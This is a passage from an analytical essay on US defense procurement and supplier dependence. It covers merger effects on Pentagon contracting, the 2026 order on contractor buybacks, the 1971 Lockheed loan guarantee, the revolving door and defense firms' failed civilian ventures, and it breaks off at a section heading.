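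Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied how the mergers affected procurement, using Pentagon records of contracts worth at least $25,000. The records for 1985 to 2001 contain about 4.3 million contract actions, meaning awards and later changes to them. They sorted these actions into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, fuel and medical services.

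Carril and Duggan used only the change in concentration that the mergers would have produced by themselves. Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading, because a firm with a much better product may win most of a market and also receive contracts without bidding. In that case, the better product would explain the lack of bidding. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares.

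The same merger can therefore matter a lot in one market and very little in another. Martin Marietta had about 21 percent of the market for weapons such as guns, but Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so their merger should have raised the concentration index there by about 0.0001. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22 percent and Martin Marietta 5 percent, which implies a rise of about 0.02. The following year, the index actually rose by 0.006 in weapons and 0.04 in guided missiles. Carril and Duggan compared markets that the mergers affected heavily with markets they barely affected.

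The mergers made procurement less competitive. A merger between two firms that each hold 10 percent of a market raises the index by 0.02. Carril and Duggan estimate that such a merger raises the share of dollars the Pentagon awards without competition, or after receiving a single bid, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. They estimate that it also moves 5.1 percent of the dollars from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which on average accounted for about 15 percent. A contractor with a fixed-price contract keeps any savings and bears any overrun, while under a cost-plus contract the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee.

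Carril and Duggan used a failed merger to test whether firms had merged because they already expected contracts to become easier to get. In July 1997 Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced plans to combine, but the Justice Department objected and the firms gave up a year later. If expectations were driving the result, noncompetitive awards should also have grown in the markets where those two firms overlapped. Carril and Duggan found no such increase, which helps to rule out that explanation. They also generated random mergers between top contractors. These produced results as strong as the real ones about 4 percent of the time for competition and 8 percent for contract type, so the finding on cost-plus contracts is somewhat less secure.

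Carril and Duggan found no sign that the Pentagon's costs rose. They looked at this in three ways:

- **Total spending.** Spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, by about 9 percent for the merger of two 10 percent firms, though the estimate is imprecise.
- **Changes after the award.** Modifications and terminations, which are a rough sign of costly renegotiation, made up a smaller share of contract actions.
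- **Major weapons programs.** Among 194 large programs, the estimated cost of those run by merging firms rose by 1 to 2 percent relative to the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Whether the Pentagon's buying power held prices down

The evidence on costs is weaker than the evidence on competition. The contract records do not include quantities, so Carril and Duggan could not calculate what the Pentagon paid per unit. Total spending can fall even when prices rise. In the example above, replacing competition with a sole seller raises the price from $55 to $70 but lowers total spending from $2,475 to $2,100.

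The weapons programs are more informative because the Pentagon has to report their costs to Congress in detail. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase of about 13 percent or a fall of about 9 percent. The 1 to 2 percent estimate also comes from comparing the same programs before and after a merger, so it gives little information about what merged firms charged for programs they started later. If the mergers weakened competition for everyone, prices may have risen at other firms too, although Carril and Duggan saw no large increase in either group.

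Carril and Duggan think that if costs did stay flat, the most likely reason is the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed Martin gets about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government and wants to keep winning contracts. A contractor that overcharges on one program may lose later ones, especially when Congress is watching the program closely. This fits resource dependence theory well, since the threat of losing contracts works only because the contractor has so few other customers.

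The mergers may also have made the firms more efficient, and savings on overhead and idle factories could have offset higher profit margins. Carril and Duggan's data cannot distinguish this explanation from buyer power. Comparing products might help, because buyer power should hold down prices more for missiles, which few others buy, than for fuel or software, which have many private customers. Efficiency gains need not follow that pattern. Carril and Duggan say a definitive answer needs more research. They also could not observe quality, so they would have missed it if a contractor with fewer rivals kept its price steady but did less testing.

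Another problem with using the study to test the price prediction is that the Pentagon was the dominant buyer both before and after the mergers. The study therefore cannot show whether the Pentagon pays less than buyers in a competitive market would. At most, it shows that the mergers did not raise the Pentagon's prices much.

The contracts suggest that the Pentagon did lose something, since merged firms may have used their stronger position to make it carry more of the risk of cost overruns. Carril and Duggan also consider a more innocent explanation for the fall in competitive awards. Auctions are less useful when there are few bidders, so officials may have sensibly preferred to negotiate. If the first account is right, the mergers shifted bargaining power toward the contractors, who used it to get safer contracts.

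The Pentagon may not be able to use all the power that the monopsony model gives a sole buyer. One reason is that the buyer in the model gets a lower price by buying less, while the armed forces usually decide how many missiles or aircraft they need before they discuss the price. If the Pentagon in the example had already settled on 45 parts, it would have to pay $55, the same as in a competitive market. It could still bargain, but it would have given up the monopsonist's main way of lowering the price.

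The Pentagon also buys through many separate contracting offices rather than as a single buyer. Carril and Duggan counted more than 3,000 in their data, all working under rules about when they may skip competition and what kinds of contract they should use. A contracting officer who buys radar parts can't threaten to move all of the Pentagon's business at once, as a private company with a few suppliers could.

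The most important limit is probably that the Pentagon needs its suppliers to survive. A firm that closes a production line because of low prices may not be able to reopen it in a crisis. Officials encouraged the mergers because they thought budget cuts would endanger at least half the firms making combat jets, missiles and satellites. A buyer with this worry cannot push prices as low as the short-run model allows.

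### Hold-up and cost-plus contracts

Low prices can discourage a supplier from investing in what a single customer wants. So can the risk of hold-up, in which the customer promises a good price but insists on a lower one once the supplier has spent the money.

Suppose a missile plant would cost a contractor $60 million to build, and filling the Pentagon's order would cost another $40 million, for a total of $100 million. The Pentagon values the missiles at $150 million and offers $110 million, so both sides would gain. But once the plant is built, the contractor could sell it to a civilian firm for only $10 million. It is then better off filling the order at any price above $50 million, which covers the $40 million cost of filling it and the $10 million the contractor gives up by not selling the plant. If the Pentagon then cuts its offer to $60 million, the contractor will accept and lose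 $40 million on the project. A contractor that foresees this will not build the plant, so the Pentagon will not get its missiles.

The same investment can also trap the buyer. If nobody else could build a second plant in time, the contractor could demand anything up to $150 million. Once the plant is built, the two sides are in a bilateral monopoly, and the price can fall anywhere from $50 million to $150 million, even if ten firms competed for the original order. Design changes can have a similar effect, since each one reopens the price when the Pentagon has only one possible supplier. Altman (2026), in *Pentagon Is Making A Naughty Or Nice List Of Defense Contractors*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as calling the department "a bad customer" that keeps changing its mind about what it wants, which makes it harder for firms to deliver on time.

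A cost-plus contract removes part of this danger. If the government reimburses the $60 million as the contractor spends it, the contractor has much less of its own money at stake when the Pentagon tries to renegotiate. Economists also give another reason for using such contracts, which is that they are easier to adapt when the design changes. But they give the contractor little reason to save money, and US officials have tried for years to limit them, arguing that they encourage waste.

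The protection covers only work the government has already ordered. A contractor that enlarges a factory with its own money normally recovers the cost gradually, through overhead charged to later contracts. If the orders stop, it does not recover the rest. Cost-plus contracts therefore do little to encourage firms to build capacity ahead of orders, which by 2026 the US government wanted its contractors to do.

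### The 2026 order on buybacks and dividends

Carril and Duggan did not measure investment, so they did not test the second part of the price prediction. A 2026 dispute bears on it more directly. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had used up large stocks of American weapons, and contractors could not replace them fast enough. In an executive order signed on January 7, 2026, President Trump blamed the delay partly on contractors paying cash to shareholders instead of expanding production.

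The text, in the Federal Register's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), begins with what looks like an immediate ban. Large contractors that underperform may not pay dividends or buy back their own stock "in any way, shape, or form" until they deliver better products on time and on budget. The rest of the order is more limited. It gave the defense secretary 30 days to identify makers of critical weapons that had paid out money to shareholders while doing any of the following:

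- underperforming on their contracts
- investing too little of their own capital in production capacity
- giving too little priority to US government work
- producing too slowly

A firm on the list would have 15 days to offer a remediation plan approved by its board. If the plan fell short, the secretary could use the contract's enforcement terms or the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production for national defense.

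The order went further by using future contracts to regulate the firms' payouts to shareholders and their executives' pay. Within 60 days, the Pentagon was to start including in new and renewed contracts a clause that banned buybacks and distributions to shareholders during periods of poor performance. Executives' bonuses would have to depend on delivery and production rather than on short-term financial measures such as free cash flow. If the secretary found that a firm was underperforming, the Pentagon could also freeze its executives' base salaries, apart from adjustments for inflation. The secretary would decide what counted as underperformance. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the order neither defined its key terms nor set any metrics.

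The order also instructed the defense secretary to consider ending the government's support for an underperforming firm's arms sales abroad. Foreign governments are an American missile maker's obvious alternative customers, like the airlines in the earlier example, but US firms need Washington's permission to sell them weapons and often rely on its diplomats to promote the sale. The Pentagon can therefore weaken a supplier's alternatives as well as withhold its own business, so the share of a contractor's sales made abroad will overstate its independence.

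Trump threatened to take away the contracts of RTX, Raytheon's parent company, unless it invested more in plants and equipment. On earnings calls in late January, contractors talked about billions of dollars in new investment while defending their dividends. On February 6 Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, emailed executives that the department had finished its first reviews and would decide which firms were failing to comply. The president met industry executives in March and planned another meeting for June, according to CBS News' *Trump expected to meet with defense contractors Wednesday amid Iran peace talks* (2026).

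Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36 percent less on buybacks and dividends in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the staff of Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies* also reports the senators' finding that many of the firms increased capital spending. Part of that quarter passed before the Pentagon decided which firms were at fault, so if the order caused the cuts, the threat alone probably caused some of them.

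This is one quarter's data, with no comparison group, from two senators who were promoting a bill to write the order into law. Firms might have cut buybacks anyway because they needed cash for new factories. The change also did not affect every kind of payment equally. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lockheed Martin Q3 2026* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin announced its twenty-fourth annual dividend increase in a row in October. Shareholders tend to take a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, but companies can usually pause a buyback without alarming them, so contractors may have cut the payments that were easiest to cut.

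The Pentagon was also offering money and guarantees. It agreed with Lockheed Martin and RTX to expand munitions production, and it invested $1 billion in L3Harris to speed up missile production. A multiyear contract for interceptor missiles helped raise Lockheed's backlog to a record $292 billion. These are the standard remedies for hold-up, because a firm with years of orders in hand, or with government money in its plant, risks less by adding capacity. They could explain much of the new investment even if the order had no effect.

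The order can be read as evidence for the second part of the price prediction. It criticizes firms for putting too little of their own capital into capacity for the government, which is what we would expect from suppliers that fear hold-up. But the criticism came from the customer, which had an interest in making its suppliers pay for the expansion. The firms may also have held back for simpler reasons, such as pressure from investors or uncertainty about how long the wars would last.

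In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a restriction on stock buybacks by defense contractors as part of its annual defense bill (Jamison 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). A motion to bring the bill to the Senate floor failed, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026), though negotiators could still use the committee's version in talks with the House.

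In early October, while the House and Senate were reconciling their bills, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged them to drop the provision. The Chamber, which lobbies for American business, said the provision would restrict buybacks and dividends at any company with a Pentagon procurement contract, and could force companies to leave defense work entirely.

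A lobby group has good reason to exaggerate this danger, but it is more credible for some firms than for others. Lockheed Martin cannot plausibly stop selling to the customer that provides most of its revenue, but a software company that makes 3 percent of its sales to the Pentagon may well do so if the contract comes with rules about dividends for all its shareholders. Such conditions would then fall hardest on the suppliers least able to refuse them and drive away some of the commercial firms the Pentagon has been trying to attract. That would leave the Pentagon more dependent on the large contractors it was complaining about.

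The dispute over payouts also shows why contractors value Congress, which can remove a condition that the Pentagon wants to impose. In November 2026 the White House moved to control contractors' dealings with Congress too. Under a new order, described by Wakeman (2026) in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold any information that the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

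## The Lockheed loan guarantee of 1971 and contractors' hold on the Pentagon

Contractors have asked Congress for money as well as for help against the Pentagon's conditions. In the summer of 1971, Congress voted by very narrow margins to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed Aircraft, then the largest US defense contractor. The leverage prediction is that the state protects suppliers it cannot replace. The state protected Lockheed even though the Pentagon's second-in-command had told the Senate that the armed forces could manage without the company.

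### How Lockheed ran out of money

Lockheed's main military problem was the C-5A, a giant transport plane for the Air Force. Truthout's *Weapons That Will Never Die* puts the program's cost overrun at $2 billion by the first test flight in 1968. The Air Force eventually paid more for 31 fewer planes. Because it bore part of the overrun, Lockheed itself lost less than $2 billion. Lockheed was also claiming $159 million from the Navy, which agreed in 1971 to settle for $62 million.

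According to Acquisition Talk's *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations*, the Pentagon bailed Lockheed out of the C-5A contract in 1970, before Congress took up the loans, and the largest previous bailout had been $5 million. Smaller rescues were not unusual. Elmer Staats, head of Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), told a Senate hearing in 1969 that the government sometimes protected weapons makers from catastrophic losses to preserve the industry.

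On the civilian side, Lockheed had spent $900 million developing the TriStar, a 250-seat airliner. Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines, had so much trouble with the contract that government-appointed receivers took it over. According to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*, Lockheed's banks then refused to lend more without a federal guarantee, under which the banks would supply the money and the government would repay them if Lockheed couldn't.

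### The fight in Congress

Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, said that the company would fail if the TriStar did. Lockheed estimated that this would eliminate 60,000 jobs at the company, its subcontractors and the businesses around them. Subcontractors, airlines and banks also stood to lose up to $1 billion they had invested in the plane. Supporters added that other countries subsidized their aircraft makers. Senator John Tower, who led the supporters in the Senate, called Lockheed a very safe risk because it had $4 billion in orders and had just made a profit. The banks evidently disagreed, since they would not lend the money without a guarantee.

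David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, supported the guarantee but gave the most damaging testimony. He warned against a precedent of helping any company in trouble and said Lockheed's failure would be "troublesome" for the Pentagon rather than a "disaster". He also doubted Lockheed's claim that it would break even on the TriStar at no more than 265 planes, and thought the number was well over 300. Time reported that the heads of rival firms were already working out which parts of Lockheed they would like to buy.

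Nixon administration officials lobbied for the guarantee by phoning sympathetic bankers and industrialists, who phoned their congressmen. Machinists and scientists bought newspaper advertisements supporting it, and aerospace workers organized a boycott of Wisconsin cheese and beer to pressure one of the state's senators, William Proxmire, who was the leading opponent. The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48.

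This only partly fits the leverage prediction. The strongest pressure for the rescue seems to have come from people who stood to lose jobs or money on a civilian airliner. If the Pentagon's need for Lockheed had driven the rescue, we would expect the Pentagon to have pushed hardest. Packard had a reason to play down that need, since admitting dependence on a supplier invites the supplier to ask for more. But he was testifying in favor of the plan, and showing alarm would have helped it.

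Lockheed soon needed to borrow more than it had forecast. While Congress was considering the act, the company expected its guaranteed loans to peak at $150 million. By February 1973 it was forecasting $210 million, with full repayment by the end of 1975. Ten months later, GAO reported, Lockheed thought it might need the whole $250 million and might not repay it before the end of 1977.

The loans peaked at $245 million in September 1974. In October 1977 Lockheed and its 24 banks replaced the guarantee with an ordinary $100 million line of credit, which Lockheed used to pay off the last $63 million of guaranteed debt. Staats (1978), in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, reported that the government had collected $26.5 million in fees and $4.9 million in interest on those fees, and had earned $30.5 million after $0.9 million in expenses.

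The taxpayer made money, but the guarantee may still have included a subsidy, because the government had carried a risk. Its earnings were about 12 percent of the peak debt. If we ignore the collateral Lockheed had pledged, those earnings covered the risk only if the chance of losing the full $245 million was below about one in eight. The banks knew the company well and would not take that risk themselves.

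### How a buyer can be powerful and trapped

In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that Pfeffer and Salancik had failed to separate mutual dependence, the sum of the two sides' dependences, from power imbalance, the gap between them. They studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, because companies that need each other badly both have something to gain from merging. Power imbalance made mergers less likely. A weak firm may want to merge with the company that dominates it, but the dominant company has little reason to give up its advantage.

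One way to measure dependence is by what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Most of the Pentagon's loss would come from going without the product while another firm prepared to make it.

| | Missile maker | Electronics firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's loss | $900 million | $250 million |
| Pentagon's loss | $700 million | $50 million |
| Power imbalance, in the Pentagon's favor | $200 million | $200 million |
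| Mutual dependence | $1,600 million | $300 million |

*Invented figures for two suppliers.*

The Pentagon has the same advantage over both suppliers. But suppose it asks each for a concession worth $100 million and threatens to leave if refused. Leaving the electronics firm would cost the Pentagon $50 million, less than the concession is worth, so the firm should take the threat seriously. Leaving the missile maker would cost the Pentagon $700 million, so the company's executives have good reason to suspect a bluff, though they may well give in because the company has even more to lose.

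The difference is greater if the supplier runs out of money. Threatening to take away its contracts is then useless, because the firm has nothing left to concede. The Pentagon should be willing to spend up to $700 million to keep the missile maker in business, but no more than $50 million on the electronics firm. A buyer can therefore dictate how a healthy supplier keeps its accounts or pays its executives and still have to rescue it a year later. The cost of switching matters just as much for software, as the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic's Claude models showed in 2026.

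Emerson had suggested that when two parties need each other this much, the relationship may control both. There is some evidence that greater power can hurt the stronger side. In *Social Forces*, Piskorski and Casciaro used profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 to test whether more relative power always raises profits. They argue that the stronger party takes a larger share of the gains, but that the weaker one resents this and trades less often. Where mutual dependence is high, the total gains can shrink so much that the stronger party would have done better as an equal.

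The Pentagon cannot merge with a contractor, but the loan guarantee gave the government some of the benefits of a merger. The government held a claim on Lockheed's assets, and Staats's auditors continuously monitored whether the company could repay.

### New contracts for idle production lines

Officials can also protect a supplier less visibly, by timing and designing new weapons to suit its factories. The political scientist James Kurth made this argument to Congress in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). Under what he called the follow-on imperative, a major production line that was about to fall idle got a new contract, usually for an improved version of what it already made. Kurth thought this rule often described events better than the official account, in which a military service decides that it needs a weapon, asks for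 bids and chooses the most cost-effective design.

Kurth found nine such lines in the aerospace industry. A line normally began its new contract within a year of finishing the old one. With aircraft, which take about three years to develop, the Pentagon usually awarded the new contract about three years before production of the old plane was due to end.

| Production line | Successive contracts |
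|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber, F-111 fighter-bomber, F-16 fighter |
| Rockwell International | B-70 and B-1 bombers; Apollo program and space shuttle |
| Boeing | Minuteman, Minuteman III and MX missiles |
| Lockheed, California (missiles) | Polaris, Poseidon and Trident submarine missiles |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-130, C-141 and C-5A transports, then modifications of the last two |
| McDonnell | F-4 and F-15 fighters |
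| Douglas | Nike Zeus and Spartan antimissile missiles |
| Grumman | Part of the F-111, then the F-14 fighter |
| Vought | F-8 and A-7 aircraft |

By Kurth's count, the rule could explain 15 of the 17 major contracts the government awarded from 1960 to 1977. The exceptions were Apollo and the C-15 transport.

Specialization alone would produce much of this pattern, because a company that has just built a submarine missile is usually the best qualified to build the next one. Some of the matches are also loose. Development of the B-1 began six years after the B-70 program ended, and the F-111 counts as a successor to the B-58 only if a large fighter-bomber is treated as similar to a small bomber. Kurth chose most of the lines because they belonged to companies winning about $1 billion a year in contracts. A company that lost its line in the early 1960s and shrank would not be on the list, so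 the sample favors firms that kept winning.

Kurth's best evidence is three contracts that went to a different company from the one preferred on technical grounds by the official board that compared the bids. The board chose Boeing for the F-111 and the C-5A, and Martin for Apollo. Higher officials overruled it each time, and the contracts went to General Dynamics, Lockheed and North American (later part of Rockwell). Officials can overrule a board for other reasons, such as price, but technical merit evidently did not settle these awards. For most of the other contracts the board's choice was secret, so we can't tell how unusual such reversals were.

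Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Kurth, accepted the pattern but explained it differently. A company with no work coming in puts its best engineers on the next bid and offers a very low price, sometimes below its costs. A company that has just won a large contract can do neither. In his view, companies with idle production lines win because they are "lean and hungry", and the buyer benefits, at least until costs exceed the contract price. Kurth agreed that this explained some awards. He also thought that the Trident missile fitted his pattern but was still in the national interest.

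Gansler offered a counterexample from the same year. The Navy wanted about 300 helicopters, and the manufacturer Vertol risked going out of business without the order. The Pentagon gave the work to a rival that already had a production line for more than 1,000 similar aircraft, because extending that line would be cheaper than opening a new one.

Researchers seem to have done little to test the pattern statistically since then, but Kurth's testimony allows a rough check. He listed four production lines that were running out of work in 1977 and expected strong pressure to find them more. Three of them got new work. Boeing won the contract for an air-launched cruise missile in 1980, President Reagan revived Rockwell's B-1 in 1981, and Lockheed's Georgia plant received an order for a new version of the C-5 in 1982. Vought never again built a major new aircraft of its own. But military spending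 was rising fast in those years, so most large contractors would have found work anyway.

### Former officials on the payroll

A contractor may also try to gain influence by hiring the people who used to buy from it, a form of co-optation. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found about 6,600 former military officers and civilian employees with security clearances working for defense contractors in fiscal years 1986 and 1987. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) counted 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials at 52 contractors in 2006. The latest count, in GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), was 1,718 at 14 contractors in 2019. Each count covered different companies and kinds of official, so the figures do not show that such hiring declined.

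About 94 percent of the 1,718 had worked in acquisition below the top ranks, for example as program managers or contracting officers, and only 75 had been generals or admirals. Together, the 1,718 made up about 0.11 percent of the companies' workforces. Weapons makers hired far more of them than other suppliers did. Raytheon had 315 and Lockheed Martin 253, while the drug distributor McKesson had ten or fewer despite $2.7 billion in Pentagon contracts.

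Resource dependence theory predicts this difference, since McKesson has many other customers and a missile maker has few. But Atlantic Diving Supply, which sells equipment to the armed forces and had $3.1 billion in Pentagon contracts, also employed ten or fewer. Perhaps companies that develop complicated weapons simply need people who understand how the Pentagon buys them.

*Brass Parachutes*, by the watchdog group POGO, counted 645 instances in 2018 of the top 20 contractors employing former senior officials, officers, members of Congress or senior congressional staff. Nearly 90 percent of these jobs were as registered lobbyists. The figure counts jobs rather than people, since one lobbyist can work for several contractors.

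Figures like these show that contractors have access to officials, but not that the access changed anyone's decisions. GAO came a little closer to showing this in 2008, when it estimated that at least 422 of the former officials could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had once overseen. It added that every one of these cases could have a proper justification.

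Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease from Boeing, where she was about to take a job. To find out whether such deals are common, Emery and Faccio (2024), in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018. They reasoned that a firm's contracts should increase before an official arrives if the job is a reward for past favors, and afterward if the firm is hiring the official for knowledge or contacts.

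When someone joined a firm within two years of leaving an agency, the firm's chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74 to 87 percent compared with its earlier average. People who had been out of government for longer made no such difference, which suggests that the effect comes from recent knowledge or contacts.

But the chance of a contract was already 75 percent higher in the year before the official arrived. Emery and Faccio note that a firm may hire someone to help carry out a contract it has just won, and they found no sign that the most powerful officials brought larger rewards. They conclude that firms tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it. If so, some of the increase would have happened without the hire. They call their main findings descriptive.

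After the contracts were signed, firms that had hired a former official were more than twice as likely to renegotiate, and when they did, the price increases were 24 percent larger. The effect was concentrated in simple contracts, so unforeseen technical problems are an unlikely explanation. *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) puts the cost at nearly $30 billion over the whole period, or about $1.6 billion a year across all the agencies.

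Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, found similar behavior with a design better suited to showing cause and effect. They studied contracts around the sudden death or resignation of local politicians. A firm can't choose when a politician dies the way it can choose when to hire a former official. They found that politically connected firms bid low at first and later negotiated better amounts, deadlines and incentives.

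Another test uses the sudden rise in defense spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ağca and Igan, writing in ProMarket, compared how much more contractors with and without political connections received afterward:

| Type of connection | Increase for firms with it | Increase for firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% |
| Campaign contributions | 40% | 12% |
| Board ties to the Pentagon | 55% | 14% |

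Among firms that lobbied, the smaller ones and those with weaker results received larger contracts. This is fairly good evidence of influence. Without this finding, merit might explain the gap, since large firms can both afford lobbyists and expand production quickly. Ağca and Igan say their results do not entirely rule out an innocent explanation, such as lobbyists helping clients write better bids. The typical firm in their sample had only $1.9 million in defense contracts before the attacks. The Pentagon could easily replace a firm of that size, so any power its connections gave it was different from the leverage of a supplier the state cannot do without.

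### Protecting capacity or protecting the company

A government may have good reason to rescue a contractor, since it may need the production line in a crisis. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions* compares four munitions whose production grew at very different rates after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Output rose most for those that the armed services already had on contract. Peacetime orders that keep a production line open can look like favors to a contractor but turn out to be useful ten years later.

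But a government can keep a factory running without saving the company that owns it. Lockheed's missile plant would still have been there after a bankruptcy, and rivals were interested in buying parts of the business. The government could have helped a new owner take over the military work and left the TriStar's backers to bear their own losses. Still, a bankruptcy could have been slow and chaotic while submarine missiles were in production, and officials may have thought $250 million in guarantees was a cheap way to avoid it.

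The large contractors may also not be where capacity is scarce. Both Kurth and Thomas Jones, who ran the aircraft maker Northrop, thought adding shifts at an efficient plant in an emergency was better than keeping a half-empty one open. When Congress asked for more tanks in 1974, after the previous year's war in the Middle East, the tank plants had room, according to Gansler, but only one supplier made steel castings of the right size, and it preferred commercial work.

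Gansler also reported that some of the few remaining makers of critical parts had raised their prices by 300 to 500 percent in one year. This fits the leverage prediction better than the Lockheed rescue does, because these suppliers were hard to replace and could raise prices without 60,000 jobs at stake or a campaign in Congress.

If the public interest drives rescues, officials should help suppliers with no substitute, whatever their size, and should be able to name the capability the country would otherwise lose. Help driven by capture should go where the jobs and votes are. Kurth noted that six of his nine lines were in California, Texas and New York, which carry great weight in presidential elections. Saving the shareholders would also suggest capture, because a government concerned only with capacity has no reason to do so. The best evidence would be internal assessments that the Pentagon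 wrote before the lobbying began, because officials and companies choose their public testimony with its effect in mind.

In Lockheed's case, Packard's testimony and the use of the money for an airliner suggest political pressure. The terms suggest otherwise, since the government charged fees, took collateral and lost no money. An industry with a firm hold on Congress would also have won by more than one vote in the Senate. Packard feared that other contractors would follow, but Lockheed was the only company that ever applied under the 1971 act. Its borrowing did, however, eventually use nearly all of the $250 million the act allowed.

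## Defense firms that tried to sell to other customers

The avoidance prediction is that a firm dependent on one customer will look for others. Lockheed's TriStar, the airliner that nearly bankrupted the company, was also an attempt to find customers other than the Pentagon. American contractors twice had strong reasons to do this. Defense spending fell as the Vietnam War wound down and again after 1985, and the collapse of the Soviet Union then made deeper cuts almost certain.

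Some contractors merged, and nearly all wanted to sell more weapons abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reported in *Defense Companies* (1992) that most large contractors ranked conversion last among their options. Conversion means using a company's existing plant, workers and know-how to make a new civilian product. The contractors remembered what had happened to the firms that tried it in the 1970s.

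### Boeing's rail cars

Boeing's helicopter division, Boeing Vertol, employed 13,000 people at its plant during the Vietnam War and 4,300 by the mid-1970s. As helicopter orders fell, its managers decided to build light rail cars, a modern kind of trolley. They had good reasons. The factory they planned to use had belonged to a locomotive maker, and forecasters expected American cities to buy about 2,000 cars during the 1970s. The federal Urban Mass Transportation Administration (UMTA) provided 80 percent of cities' capital funds for transit. It also wanted a standard national design and gave Boeing contracts to help develop the specifications.

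Boston ordered 175 cars in May 1973. Boeing agreed to a tight schedule that left no time for long trials, then modified cars on the production line to avoid late penalties. The first cars entered service in December 1976. Within weeks they had trouble with their brakes and other major components, and Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year. Boston stopped accepting cars in June 1978, when it had 135.

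The two sides settled in November 1979, on terms described in GAO's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority's Termination of Contract for Light Rail Vehicles* (1980). Boeing kept the other 40 cars and agreed to pay $40 million, less about $5.6 million in deductions. It also promised parts for modifying the cars Boston already had, and the city's transit authority valued those parts at $20 million to $27 million. Together, the cash and parts came to about 80 to 90 percent of the project's $68.3 million cost. By then 41 of the 135 cars did not run. GAO listed poor design, negligence by the transit authority, accidents and the stripping of cars for parts among the causes, but did not try to apportion the blame.

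Boeing's cars were also expensive. When Cleveland asked for bids in 1977, Boeing wanted more than $750,000 for each car, and a competitor won with a price of $645,000.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing ever solved the technical problems. OTA says the later San Francisco cars, and Chicago cars that went through longer tests, gave years of reliable service. But San Francisco's transit agency, SFMTA, remembers the city's Boeing cars for their frequent breakdowns in its *History in Motion*. OTA got some of its information from an employee of Allied Signal, which had worked with Boeing on the cars, so SFMTA is probably the better source on San Francisco.

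Boeing left the rail car business at the end of the 1970s. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration had stopped pushing for a standard car, so each city could demand its own design, and military orders were growing again. At its largest, the rail car operation employed 550 people, about 4 percent of the plant's wartime workforce, so it would have replaced little of the lost helicopter work even if the cars had run perfectly.

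### Grumman's buses

Grumman made the F-14 fighter for the Navy. According to *Grumman Corporation*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, the firm was losing $1 million on each plane in the 1970s and refused to deliver more until the government covered its losses. The Pentagon gave in. Grumman still expected fewer F-14 orders, and in 1978 it bought Flxible, an Ohio bus maker, from another aerospace company, Rohr Industries. Flxible already had a factory and a place in the market, so Grumman did not have to retrain aircraft workers or find its first customers.

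Flxible's new bus, the Model 870, was a Rohr design. New York City put 637 of them into service in 1980 and withdrew them all in December, after four months, because about 150 had cracks in the undercarriage. The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y., L.A. sideline new buses to inspect cracks* reported that the city's transit authority also withheld $46 million it owed Grumman. Chicago replaced 205 of its buses with 100 old school buses, and in Houston only about 275 of 475 worked on a given day. Grumman set aside $7 million to weld more than 200 pounds of steel plate to each undercarriage, but Time reported that the first of New York's repaired buses cracked again in stress tests.

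Grumman eventually agreed to modify about 2,900 buses and extend their warranties. It sold Flxible in 1983. *Flxible*, a page on the fan-edited wiki Fandom, gives the price as $41 million and the loss as 25 percent. Even if the loss figure is right, it excludes the cost of the repairs and of settling lawsuits with New York and Chicago.

In February 1984, New York retired all 851 of its Grumman Flxible buses, which had cost $92.2 million. GAO surveyed 63 transit systems for *New York City Transit Authority's Withdrawal of Its Grumman Flxible Buses* (1984), and 35 of the 55 that replied were satisfied with the bus overall. Fifteen had taken buses off the road at some point over safety concerns, but only New York had done so permanently. Neglect does not seem to explain this, since New York generally inspected its buses at least as often as Grumman suggested.

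Grumman said it had tested the 870 more thoroughly than any earlier Flxible bus. But the tests followed aerospace practice, with a computer analysis, a test to destruction and a drive on a "torture track". Nobody ran the bus for months on city streets with potholes. Although Grumman had bought a company that knew how to make and sell buses, the new model went into service before anyone knew how it would hold up.

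### Why civilian markets were hard to enter

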